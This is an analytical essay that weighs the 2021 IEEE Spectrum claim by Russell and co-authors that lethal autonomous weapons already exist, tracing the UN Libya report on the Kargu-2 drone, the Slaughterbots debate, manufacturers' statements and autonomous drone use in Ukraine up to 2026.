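# The 2021 claim that lethal autonomous weapons already exist: Russell, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark in IEEE Spectrum

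## What the 2021 article claimed, and the dispute behind it

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned* is an opinion article about weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark published it on 16 June 2021 in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The date and names come from *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), a notice by CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Tegmark and Aguirre are physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and Javorsky headed its work on autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2021).

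Russell, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark were reacting to a report by the UN Panel of Experts, the independent investigators who report to the Security Council on the Libya arms embargo. The panel had described attacks in Libya in 2020 involving the Kargu-2, a quadcopter of about 7 kg from the Turkish state-owned company STM. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, a drone that carries an explosive, circles an area, then dives into a target and destroys itself. In *Academics*, a piece for the news site Futurism, Tangermann quoted Russell and the others as concluding that "the red line of autonomous targeting of humans has now been crossed."

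That sentence is easier to test as three questions: whether weapons of this kind existed in 2021, whether anyone had used them on people without human control, and whether they would spread. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others, since an army can own a drone with an autonomous mode and never use that mode. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, called it "impossible to say" whether the strike had crossed the threshold.

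### Who picks the target

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is common but not official, and the UN's disarmament office notes in *What are LAWS?* that states have never agreed on one. Diplomats usually say "lethal autonomous weapon", as did Russell and his co-authors.

Russell explained the idea with chess in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). A programmer writes and starts a chess program but does not choose its moves. The program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and it picks each move based on what is on the board. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera sees after launch, which the operator did not know when sending it off. The definition does not require self-awareness, or even much intelligence.

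Small drones that look identical can leave very different decisions to people. With a remotely piloted drone, a pilot watches the video, steers, finds a target and decides to strike. This depends on a radio link, so jamming it usually ends the attack.

Last-mile guidance partly protects drones against jamming. The pilot still finds and chooses the target, then marks it on the screen. Software tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone through the final stretch, even if the link drops.

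When the machine selects the target, people decide only before launch where to send the drone, for how long, and what sort of thing it should look for. The software then searches the area, classifies what it detects and attacks whatever fits. Nobody knows at launch which vehicle or person it will attack. Ukraine's rules prohibited fully autonomous targeting at the final stage as of June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The US Defense Department's directive is looser. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not clearly require anyone to approve each attack.

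People in this debate call such approval a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack before it happens. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as working this way, with an operator who can also call off the dive. But the safeguard may be only a setting. Verity Coyle, a campaigner who spoke to Fortune (2022), said that a human operator still made the targeting decision with these weapons but that "it is easy to remove that." A news report in The Nation Thailand on the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia pointed out that when a drone has both a remote-controlled and an autonomous mode, an outsider cannot tell whether a human made the final call. The wreck looks the same either way, and this uncertainty is the main difficulty with nearly every claim of autonomous use.

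It also matters whether a weapon is anti-materiel, meaning it aims at objects such as vehicles, radars or fuel tanks, or anti-personnel, meaning it aims at people. Machines have attacked objects by themselves for decades. Missile defences fire at incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions dive on radar signals. Conn (2018), in *The Risks Posed By Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, mentioned both of these kinds of weapon and wrote that no weapon yet existed that could specifically target people. A radar is easy to identify because it transmits a signal, but software that attacks people has to rely on their appearance to tell fighters from civilians and from fighters who are surrendering.

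Russell draws the boundary in the same place. His definition in Issues in Science and Technology covers attacks on "objects and people", yet he classes anti-missile systems as autonomous but not lethal because they target missiles. The 2021 red line therefore concerns attacks on people, and an autonomous strike on an empty truck would not cross it.

Anti-personnel mines are the obvious objection to any claim of a "first" autonomous weapon. They have killed people for more than a century without a human deciding when they explode, and the UN's disarmament office counts them among weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions. The roboticists Righetti et al. (2018) distinguish mines from autonomous weapons because a mine does not discriminate, its scope of action is limited, the Ottawa Treaty already bans it, and it has no algorithm that acquires a target and decides to kill. The distinction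 is reasonable, though convenient, and the claim about Libya depends on it.

### The film and its critics

The dispute over whether to take these weapons seriously was already several years old in 2021. In July 2015 Russell and others launched an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers signed, but it had little effect on governments. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017), Russell described a meeting where a very senior US defence official said seriously that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer system in the *Terminator* films, though nobody in the campaign had been worried about that. Russell concluded that a video might explain the danger better than more talks would, and wrote a one-page outline.

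The result was *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film that FLI funded and Space Digital produced. It premiered in Geneva in November 2017 at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. In the film, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small shaped charge, which blows open a mannequin's skull. He tells them that a $25 million order would buy enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then obtain the drones and use them against student activists and members of the US Congress. The drones are all computer graphics, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

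The argument behind the fiction was that piloted drones need trained people, which limits the size of an attack, while drones without pilots are limited only by hardware. Russell compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software contains a loop. He told Crowder that if a machine makes the decision to kill, "you can have as much death as you want." He later gave rough figures, which he called speculative, suggesting that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million such quadcopters. The explosive figure has experimental support. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre tested a three-gram shaped charge on a model of a head and rated the chances of survival as very small.

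Russell thought a slaughterbot could be built without a research breakthrough, partly because one that worked half the time would be good enough, while a self-driving car must almost never fail. He thought a team could, within a few months, build a single quadcopter that enters a building, finds a particular person by face and hands over a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the miniaturised, mass-produced weapon of the film in less than two years. The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

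Paul Scharre's criticism was of another kind. He worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and had earlier led the Pentagon working group behind the US directive on autonomy in weapons. In December 2017 he replied to the film in IEEE Spectrum with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), where he rated it highly as propaganda and called the future it depicts "very much science fiction". He did not mean that the technology was impossible. His quarrel was with what the film took for granted about governments, defences and terrorists, and he boiled this down to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprinted with approval:

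- governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones and use them as weapons of mass destruction
- no effective defence against the drones exists
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists are able to launch large coordinated attacks

Scharre wrote that these four assumptions range from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful." The film's ending depends on all four being true.

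He focused mostly on defences. He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones. He said chicken wire would stop the ones in the film, and if larger drones blasted a hole for them, as they do in the film, the defender could add another layer. A few weeks earlier, Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure. Russell said the Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large fixed-wing drone at a time, designers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and defensive swarms would have to be ready nearly everywhere someone might attack. Both men had a point, but about different victims, because chicken wire protects people behind a window better than people out on the street.

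Scharre thought that governments could keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands, but that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, since the underlying technology was already everywhere. These views are consistent if the number and quality of the weapons matter. A group might build a few crude weapons in a workshop, but it could not build the film's swarm, and Scharre did not expect it to steal or buy one. He therefore thought a treaty would not solve the problem, because it would not stop terrorists from building crude weapons themselves.

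Russell partly agreed. He said groups outside government would find it easier over time to make autonomous weapons in small quantities, but a group with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", who were still more effective. Autonomy is an advantage only when the attacker wants tens of thousands of drones. The two men therefore expected much the same from small attacks, and disagreed mainly about whether anyone would produce the drones by the tens of thousands and then lose control of them. A writer for Lawfare, a site on national security law, agreed with Russell about production, estimating that such weapons would not be difficult to mass-produce, but thought them inevitable, which does little to support a ban.

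Russell, Aguirre and Tegmark answered Scharre point by point in the same magazine in January 2018, together with Ariel Conn, who had written about the technology for FLI. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction", and they dismissed the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer as wishful thinking at best. They also argued that history contradicted Scharre's view of treaties. Russell often used chemical weapons as his example. Recipes are on the web and the chemistry is not complicated, yet under the Chemical Weapons Convention nobody mass-produces them, in part because chemical companies have to check who is ordering large amounts. A treaty of that sort has to keep weapons off the market in the large quantities the film is about, but it does not have to stop every workshop.

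Scharre ended the exchange in February 2018 with a conciliatory reply. He opened by observing that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how it will play out, for reasons as much political and institutional as technical (CNAS, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, 2018). In the same piece, he noted that within a few weeks armed groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, and eventually drones that cooperate in swarms. He did not think such groups were likely to reach a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

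### The claims of 2021

Expert opinion had not moved far by the end of 2020. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose view appears in CSET's *The military is calling in AI for support*, thought that fears of slaughterbots "appear overstated" for the foreseeable future, because the overwhelming majority of military spending on AI would go to other things. Then came the UN report, and Russell, Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark took it as proof that the future in the film had begun to arrive. They called for a treaty. The factual claims and forecasts in support of it come to five:

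- The attack in Libya was, as far as they knew, the first documented use of a lethal autonomous weapon. To confirm this, an investigator would have to show that the drones were in their autonomous mode, that nobody approved the individual strikes, and that the targets were people.
- The Kargu-2 can target fully autonomously, form swarms, keep working when an enemy jams GPS and radio links, and use facial recognition to find people. FLI repeats this description in *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* and adds: "In other words, it's a Slaughterbot." These are claims about a product, and could be true even if nobody had used the functions in Libya.
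- Events had borne out the warning of 2017 that armies would soon deploy such weapons.
- The weapons would spread easily on the arms market.
- They would "inevitably" become weapons of mass destruction, because they need no human supervision and an attacker can therefore deploy them in vast numbers.

FLI's page makes a broader claim than the red-line sentence. It presents Libya as the earliest known use of any autonomous weapon "in a real military operation", without mentioning people. Read literally, that is wrong, because missile defences had fired autonomously in real operations long before 2020. The claim could be true only if limited to human targets.

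The claim about the 2017 warning also depends on who had doubted it. If a Kargu-2 did hunt people by itself in 2020, the Russian ambassador was wrong by more than two decades, but Scharre was not wrong, because he had never denied that someone could build such a weapon. A single strike by a state-supplied drone on retreating soldiers is almost no evidence about defences, leaks to terrorists or mass attacks.

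The Kargu-2 is also much larger than the drone in the film. Russell says it carries three pounds of explosive, enough to destroy a vehicle, while the film's drone carries a few grams. A million of the film's drones fit in the shipping container he describes, but a million Kargu-2s would weigh 7,000 tonnes. The forecast of mass destruction depends on weapons that are tiny and cheap as well as autonomous, and of these three properties the Kargu-2 had at most autonomy.

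The arms-market forecast might require finished weapons to spread, or only their software. FLI's *An introduction to the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that algorithms let weapons follow the trajectory of software, becoming faster, cheaper and more numerous. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) goes further, arguing that commercial drones could already lock on to specific people and that once someone adapted that code for killing, nothing practical would stop it from spreading. The only plausible limit, it argues, was on the drones themselves. If that is right, counting arms sales will understate the spread.

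The fullest forecasts about terrorists and criminals predate the 2021 article. The 2015 open letter, quoted in Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, predicted that autonomous weapons would reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords intent on ethnic cleansing. The film dramatized this prediction, as did its November 2021 sequel, which included bank robberies and the killing of protesters. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021) observed that both films focus more on criminals and terrorists than on war between states. Around then, Futurism's *Toy Terminators* reports, Tegmark said drug cartels would be likely customers if a slaughterbot cost no more than an AK-47.

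Tegmark's cartel example is hard to reconcile with Russell's remark that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, because a cartel that wants one rival dead doesn't need a swarm. The World Economic Forum piece is closer to Russell's view. It treats small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons as equivalent to small numbers of piloted ones, and predicts that either kind would raise the civilian death toll of an atrocity from two digits to three. Forecasters take at least the lower end of that range seriously. The charity adviser Founders Pledge reports that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gives a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Scharre could accept that forecast and keep all his doubts about mass destruction.

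## What the UN report on Libya established, and what it did not

Khalifa Haftar, whose power base was in eastern Libya, sent his forces against Tripoli in April 2019, and by the end of the year neither side could advance. Haftar had fighter jets, attack helicopters and Wing Loong drones, which gave him control of the air over most of the country. The Government of National Accord (GNA), which held Tripoli and had UN recognition, relied on Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones that Haftar's air defences easily shot down. Turkey changed this within months by signing a military agreement with the GNA in November 2019 and sending frigates, anti-aircraft missiles, a jamming system and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister announced the offensive Operation Peace Storm. GNA forces, supported by howitzers and rocket launchers, broke out of Tripoli, regained the western coast in April,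 and by early June had driven Haftar's troops away from the capital.

This history comes from the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document mostly about armed groups, arms shipments, fuel smuggling and frozen assets. The case that an autonomous weapon attacked people depends on three of its sentences, two in paragraph 63 and one in paragraph 64.

### The wording of the report

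In paragraph 63 the panel wrote that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions" as examples of the autonomous weapons.

The "or" means the sentence would still be true if the unmanned combat aerial vehicles, which were piloted drones (Bayraktars and similar aircraft), had done all the hunting. "Remotely engaged" also describes a crew watching a screen at least as well as a machine acting alone. Paragraph 64 is better evidence for an autonomous attack, because the panel wrote there that both kinds of weapon continually harassed the retreating units. But it did not describe any particular attack, or state whether an operator was steering the Kargu-2s at the time.

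The remaining sentence made the report famous. In it, the panel said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, in effect "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". A drone that does not require a data link may still have one, and its operator may still be using it. Last-mile guidance could also fit most of this description, since a drone that has it can finish a dive without the link. The word "find" counts against that reading, because a weapon that has to find its target has not been given one. But "capability" refers to what a weapon can do, and the panel did not say that anyone had used this capability.

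None of the three sentences gives a date, a place or the number of drones. Newspapers put the attack in March 2020, but the only date in paragraph 63 is for the prime minister's announcement, and the panel wrote that the hunting came "subsequently". The panel recorded that it identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May, so the attacks could have taken place at almost any point that spring.

The panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 killed or wounded anybody. Several accounts suggest otherwise because of the phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64, which refers to Pantsir S-1s, the air-defence vehicles that the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. James Vincent of The Verge applied the phrase to Haftar's forces, in an article that Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints as teaching material for the Red Cross. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the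 autonomous future of warfare* describes a drone attack on a convoy "causing significant casualties". Pantsirs have crews, so people may well have died in them, but the panel attributed the Pantsir losses to the piloted aircraft and the autonomous weapons together.

### What the panel had to go on

The panel's task was to find breaches of the arms embargo. A Kargu-2 in Libya was a breach whether or not a person was flying it, so the panel had to show only that the drone was there and who had sent it. The report is firm on both points. Its table of violations includes an "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", lists Turkey as responsible, and cites annex 30, a one-page infographic about the drone. The panel used these infographics to present the details and evidence of major violations. The Observer's *Was artificial intelligence drone deployed to kill in Libya* adds that someone later recovered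 the remnants of a Kargu-2. The remnants confirm that the drone was present, but a wreck can't show what mode the drone was in.

The sources for the programming claim are much harder to assess. A single footnote, attached to the heading of the whole passage on the fighting, lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own, although the next sentence, on the jamming system, is footnoted "Confidential source". Readers therefore cannot tell whether the claim came from a soldier who had set up the drones, an officer who had heard about them, or someone who had read STM's website.

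The pandemic also restricted travel by the panel, which reached Libya only in late November 2020, after the ceasefire. Turkey did not give detailed answers to the panel's questions about arms supplies. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French critique, casts doubt on whether anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. An outside observer would need such equipment, but a member of the launch crew would know without it. The panel had confidential military sources, so the claim may be correct even though nobody outside the panel can check it.

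The claim that a machine hunted people in Libya needs several things to be true at once:

- A Kargu-2 was in Libya. The panel documented this.
- The model could select targets by itself. The panel asserted this, and STM's advertising at the time pointed the same way.
- Somebody had set the drones in Libya to do so. "Programmed" suggests it, but the panel published no evidence.
- A drone in that mode attacked people. The panel did not state this, and its mention of convoys leaves open that the targets were trucks.
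- Somebody died. The panel did not state this either.

The red line that Russell and his co-authors drew depends on everything in the list except a death, since a drone that picks out a man and misses him has still targeted him.

Later publications have not supplied the missing evidence. Writing after the panel's 2022 *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973*, Federico Borsari still found in CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* that the panel "could not provide any evidence to corroborate the autonomous mode claim".

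### What STM advertised and what it denied

STM presented the Kargu-2 at a Colombian arms fair in 2017. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017 Kargu 2 multi rotor attack UAV launched by STM* gives it a range of 5 km and an endurance of ten minutes, with software that detects, tracks and classifies targets such as vehicles and people. A drone with that range and endurance could search only briefly and near whoever launched it. The sales text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and an "autonomous and precise hit".

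Advertising like this is weak evidence. An "autonomous mode" may mean only that the drone flies itself between waypoints, and the text seems carelessly edited. A later version, in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), describes a single person carrying the drone "in both autonomous and manual modes", which confuses carrying the drone with operating it. Still, "autonomous and precise hit" is hard to read as a description of navigation.

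STM changed its wording after the UN report. Its brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, from about August 2021, limits the drone's full autonomy to navigation and says the operator carries out the whole strike, under a "Man-in-the-Loop principle". The political scientists Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, compared the old and new text and concluded that some of these weapons appear to have a latent ability to attack without human assessment. The new brochure is not entirely consistent, because it still lists an automatic target recognition system for the Kargu and offers a Kargu-compatible sensor that homes in on enemy radio transmitters and has "automatic target selection".

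The brochure also covers some of the abilities that the 2021 article listed. It describes swarming as a separate project, on which research and product development "are continuing", and navigation without GPS or a radio link as another separate system, which STM offered for its drones in general. It does not mention faces. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, attributed the claim about facial features to the manufacturer and was sceptical of it, remarking that contractors' grand claims about AI are often about as credible as a malign actor's denials. It would be hard to tell from burnt remnants whether a drone could recognise a face or join a swarm, so the article's list describes what STM was selling or developing, rather than what flew in Libya. STM (2025) showed a swarm in a video at an Istanbul arms fair, five years after the fighting near Tripoli. In it, six Kargus find a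 mock vehicle and a group of personnel, and the swarm splits automatically, with three drones diving at each.

Özgür Güleryüz, the head of STM, denied that the Kargu-2 attacks by itself. The EurAsian Times, relaying an interview with Nikkei Asia, quoted him as describing "a manual operator pressing a button", who can call off the attack at any time before impact. He said the drone used autonomy only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart, and that the technology had not reached fully autonomous attack: "we are not there yet." But software that can fly to an area and tell humans from animals already performs most of the steps in selecting a target. Letting it dive without an operator's permission may take only a small change to the program.

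İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the report, but whereas Güleryüz had said the technology was not ready, Demir said the rules forbade its use. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", but that Turkey's forces attacked only targets they had identified with complete certainty. The panel did not state who launched the Kargu-2s, and if GNA fighters did, Turkish military procedures may not have bound them.

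Both men had an interest in denying it, since Turkey was exporting drones and the UN had just accused it of breaking an embargo. So did the engineer on the Kargu project who told Borsari in October 2023 that the drone "is not programmed to attack targets without human supervision". His statement is in the present tense, and STM had already rewritten its description of the product once. The denials are a reason to doubt the panel's sentence about programming, but they do not refute it.

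### Readings by experts and the press

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, brought the passage to wide attention in May 2021 with an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He was more careful than many who cited him. WRVO (2021), a public radio station, quoted his key sentence, which begins "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack". In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said that nobody knew whether anyone had used the drone against people in its autonomous mode, "but we know the weapon can." He thought the only real question was whether an operator had chosen to do so. The university's summary, printed beside his words, nevertheless states that the UN found the Kargu-2 had contributed to the casualties.

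Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, was less convinced. In the Verge article that Rešlová reprints, he accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously, "but we don’t necessarily know if it was." He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, so even a count of the dead would not show which weapon killed them. McDonald's reading is closer to the text. "Heavily implies" fits the sentence about programming, but Kallenborn's inference also requires the sentence about hunting to describe the same drones on the same occasion, and the "or" leaves that uncertain.

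UNIDIR described two machines that would both fit the panel's wording. One carries out the whole attack from search to strike and tells targets apart by fine details. The other locks on to a shape in its camera image and follows it, much as a heat-seeking missile follows an engine. In a piece that Defense One (2021) also published, UNIDIR guessed that the drones were something in between, probably able to tell a person from a car but unable to set priorities or apply the laws of war. It added that people had "programmed" the drones for the mission, which is itself a form of control. But people program every autonomous weapon, so by that reasoning none would ever be free of human control.

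Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, considered the argument about the first death a distraction. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, he called the Libyan case a "possible use" of the drone and asked whether its use could comply with the law. A commander could largely avoid the danger to civilians by sending the drone only where there were none. Retreating soldiers pose a harder problem, because some will be wounded or trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking those who are. A camera may detect that a man has dropped his rifle but miss that he is unconscious. Nasu argued that a commander who knows a weapon cannot spare such people, and uses it anyway, may in effect be ordering that no one be left alive. This would be a serious charge if a Kargu-2 did hunt retreating troops unsupervised, so the facts he set aside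 still matter.

Much of the press coverage dropped the panel's qualifications:

- CNET, as Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* quotes it, removed the piloted aircraft and the "or" from inside its quotation of paragraph 63, so that only autonomous weapons did the hunting.
- The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* credits the UN with the phrase "autonomous mode", which does not occur in paragraph 63.
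- Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by stating flatly that a drone able to select its own targets attacked soldiers, and adds "if confirmed" a sentence later.

Others kept closer to the text. Al-Monitor quoted the passage, including its mention of piloted aircraft, and noted that the panel had not specified whether anyone was killed. Russell and his co-authors were writing in mid-June, after Kallenborn's conditional sentence and Vincent's article had appeared. They qualified the word "first" with "as far as we know", but they should have qualified "documented" instead.

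### Radars, people and the question of a first

Some specialists objected instead that an autonomous strike in Libya would have been nothing new. Their usual example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It can circle there for up to nine hours, listening for radar signals, and it dives on the source of any that match. Nobody approves the individual attack. The manufacturer calls it "an autonomous weapon". The panel also listed a Harpy among the arms supplied to the GNA's forces, the same side that had the Kargu-2. It identified the Harpy on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2.

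Borsari replies that the Harpy is predictable because a person chooses the area and the radio frequencies in advance, and the weapon cannot depart from them. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, also note that it is unclear whether anyone has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode in combat. The precedent may therefore have the same weakness as the Libyan case, a known capability without confirmed use.

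The Harop, a later Israeli model, is often cited but is a poorer example for this objection, because it carries a camera and a link through which an operator can choose the target. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020. The Observer repeated rumours that Azerbaijan had also flown Turkish-supplied AI drones there alongside remotely guided ones. That war began months after the fighting near Tripoli, so even a proven case from it would not displace Libya as the first, though it could suggest that Libya was not an isolated case. Russell made a broader claim of this kind in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022, writing that such weapons "are already being used in some current conflicts".

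The article's side can better answer the Harpy objection by distinguishing weapons that target radars from weapons that target people. Kallenborn gave Vincent the example of a child in the street, who carries no radar but whom image-recognition software might mistake for a soldier. Nasu made the same distinction, describing the Kargu-2 as an anti-personnel weapon and the Harpy as a different kind of weapon. Libya could then still be a first, but only if the target was a person. The panel mentions "logistics convoys" and "retreating" troops together, which does not settle whether it was.

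The market had moved towards weapons for use against people. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions, of which 14 were offered for use against personnel, and found references to AI in only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. But in August 2021, five months after the panel's report, the International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats in Geneva that armed forces still used autonomous weapons mostly against certain kinds of military objects, for limited periods and under close human supervision.

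## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Six months after the Red Cross gave that assessment, Russia invaded Ukraine, and small drones gradually took over much of the fighting. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukrainian drones inflicted about 95% of Russian casualties along the front (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, The New York Times). Fedorov was the leading advocate of drones, so the figure may be somewhat high. Most of these drones had a human pilot, and the pilot's radio link was their weak point.

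Both armies jam the radio signals that drones rely on. Pilots also miss because they are tired, frightened or badly trained (Breaking Defense, 2025). Last-mile guidance helps with both problems because it takes over from the pilot for the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

It does much less for the pilots, who are targets themselves. In August 2024 Russia set up a unit called Rubicon, which became skilled at destroying the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone crews depend on, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Rubicon also hunts the crews. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov's answer was to let operators fly drones at the front from any city in Ukraine, and eventually to make the drones autonomous.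 A pilot in a distant city is safer but needs a connection all the way to the drone, which brings back the problem of jamming.

Armies can also beat jamming without any autonomy, by flying a drone on a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that such drones made up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The pilot sees the picture and steers until impact, so the National Guard mostly dealt with jamming while leaving the choice of target to a person. But the cable's weight reduces the drone's explosive load and flying time.

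The cable and last-mile guidance are not much use against a moving target far behind the front. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, explains that without satellite internet or a chain of relays, an army can hit only fixed objects whose coordinates it already knows. A drone that searches by itself can also attack moving targets. The study says this is why Russia is deliberately working towards full autonomy, and argues that even a 25% error rate would not matter if there were enough drones. Russell had made nearly the same point about slaughterbots.

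### How far ordinary practice went

The only solid figure for the share of drones with such software is from 2024. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found that 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for that year definitely used AI guidance, or about 0.5 percent. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, but the share must have grown a great deal. According to Trench Art, AI targeting reached short-range explosive quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Kyiv Independent calls AI "fairly standard issue" on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that pilots fly by live video. Fedorov told Resilience Media that his ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones.

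CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, has last-mile guidance. Russia launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025.

These numbers are weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because the software usually does not choose the target. A Molniya follows the patch of the image that its operator locked on to, and cannot tell a tank from a tractor. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically do not locate, select and attack targets by themselves. A National Guard programmer similarly described the current state as "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

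Some newer software can find targets as well as follow a patch. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Ukrainian report by Мартищенко for Radio Svoboda, quotes a soldier who says that the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it, when the pilot may not even see it. A person who then accepts the target is still in the loop, but relies on the machine to have identified it correctly.

Manufacturers' claims are unreliable evidence of how far drones have come in choosing their own targets. The maker of the Russian Lancet said it had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the final approach looked more like a human pilot's. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had fielded one.

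### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker who spoke to the magazine at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. He described a single test with ten quadcopters in the Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar area of eastern Ukraine.

According to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front and then began searching for targets. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy said "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead."

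Nobody could watch the attack, so the soldiers who ran the test sent piloted drones over the area afterwards and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). They therefore inferred the deaths from what the ground looked like later, on a heavily contested stretch of front where other weapons were also killing people. Kokhanovskyy, who said that a Ukrainian military unit had carried out the test, was not there himself, so his account is second-hand.

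The date is also uncertain. New Scientist put the test two years before its article, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around the middle of 2024. But according to Glavnoe.in.ua, Kokhanovskyy placed it during counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's big counteroffensive, which included attacks around Bakhmut, was in the summer of 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were the ones attacking at Chasiv Yar. He may have meant a local counterattack in 2024, or he may have been wrong by a year. A witness who had been present could probably have settled the date. Either date is at least three years after the fighting in Libya, so the order of events is not in doubt.

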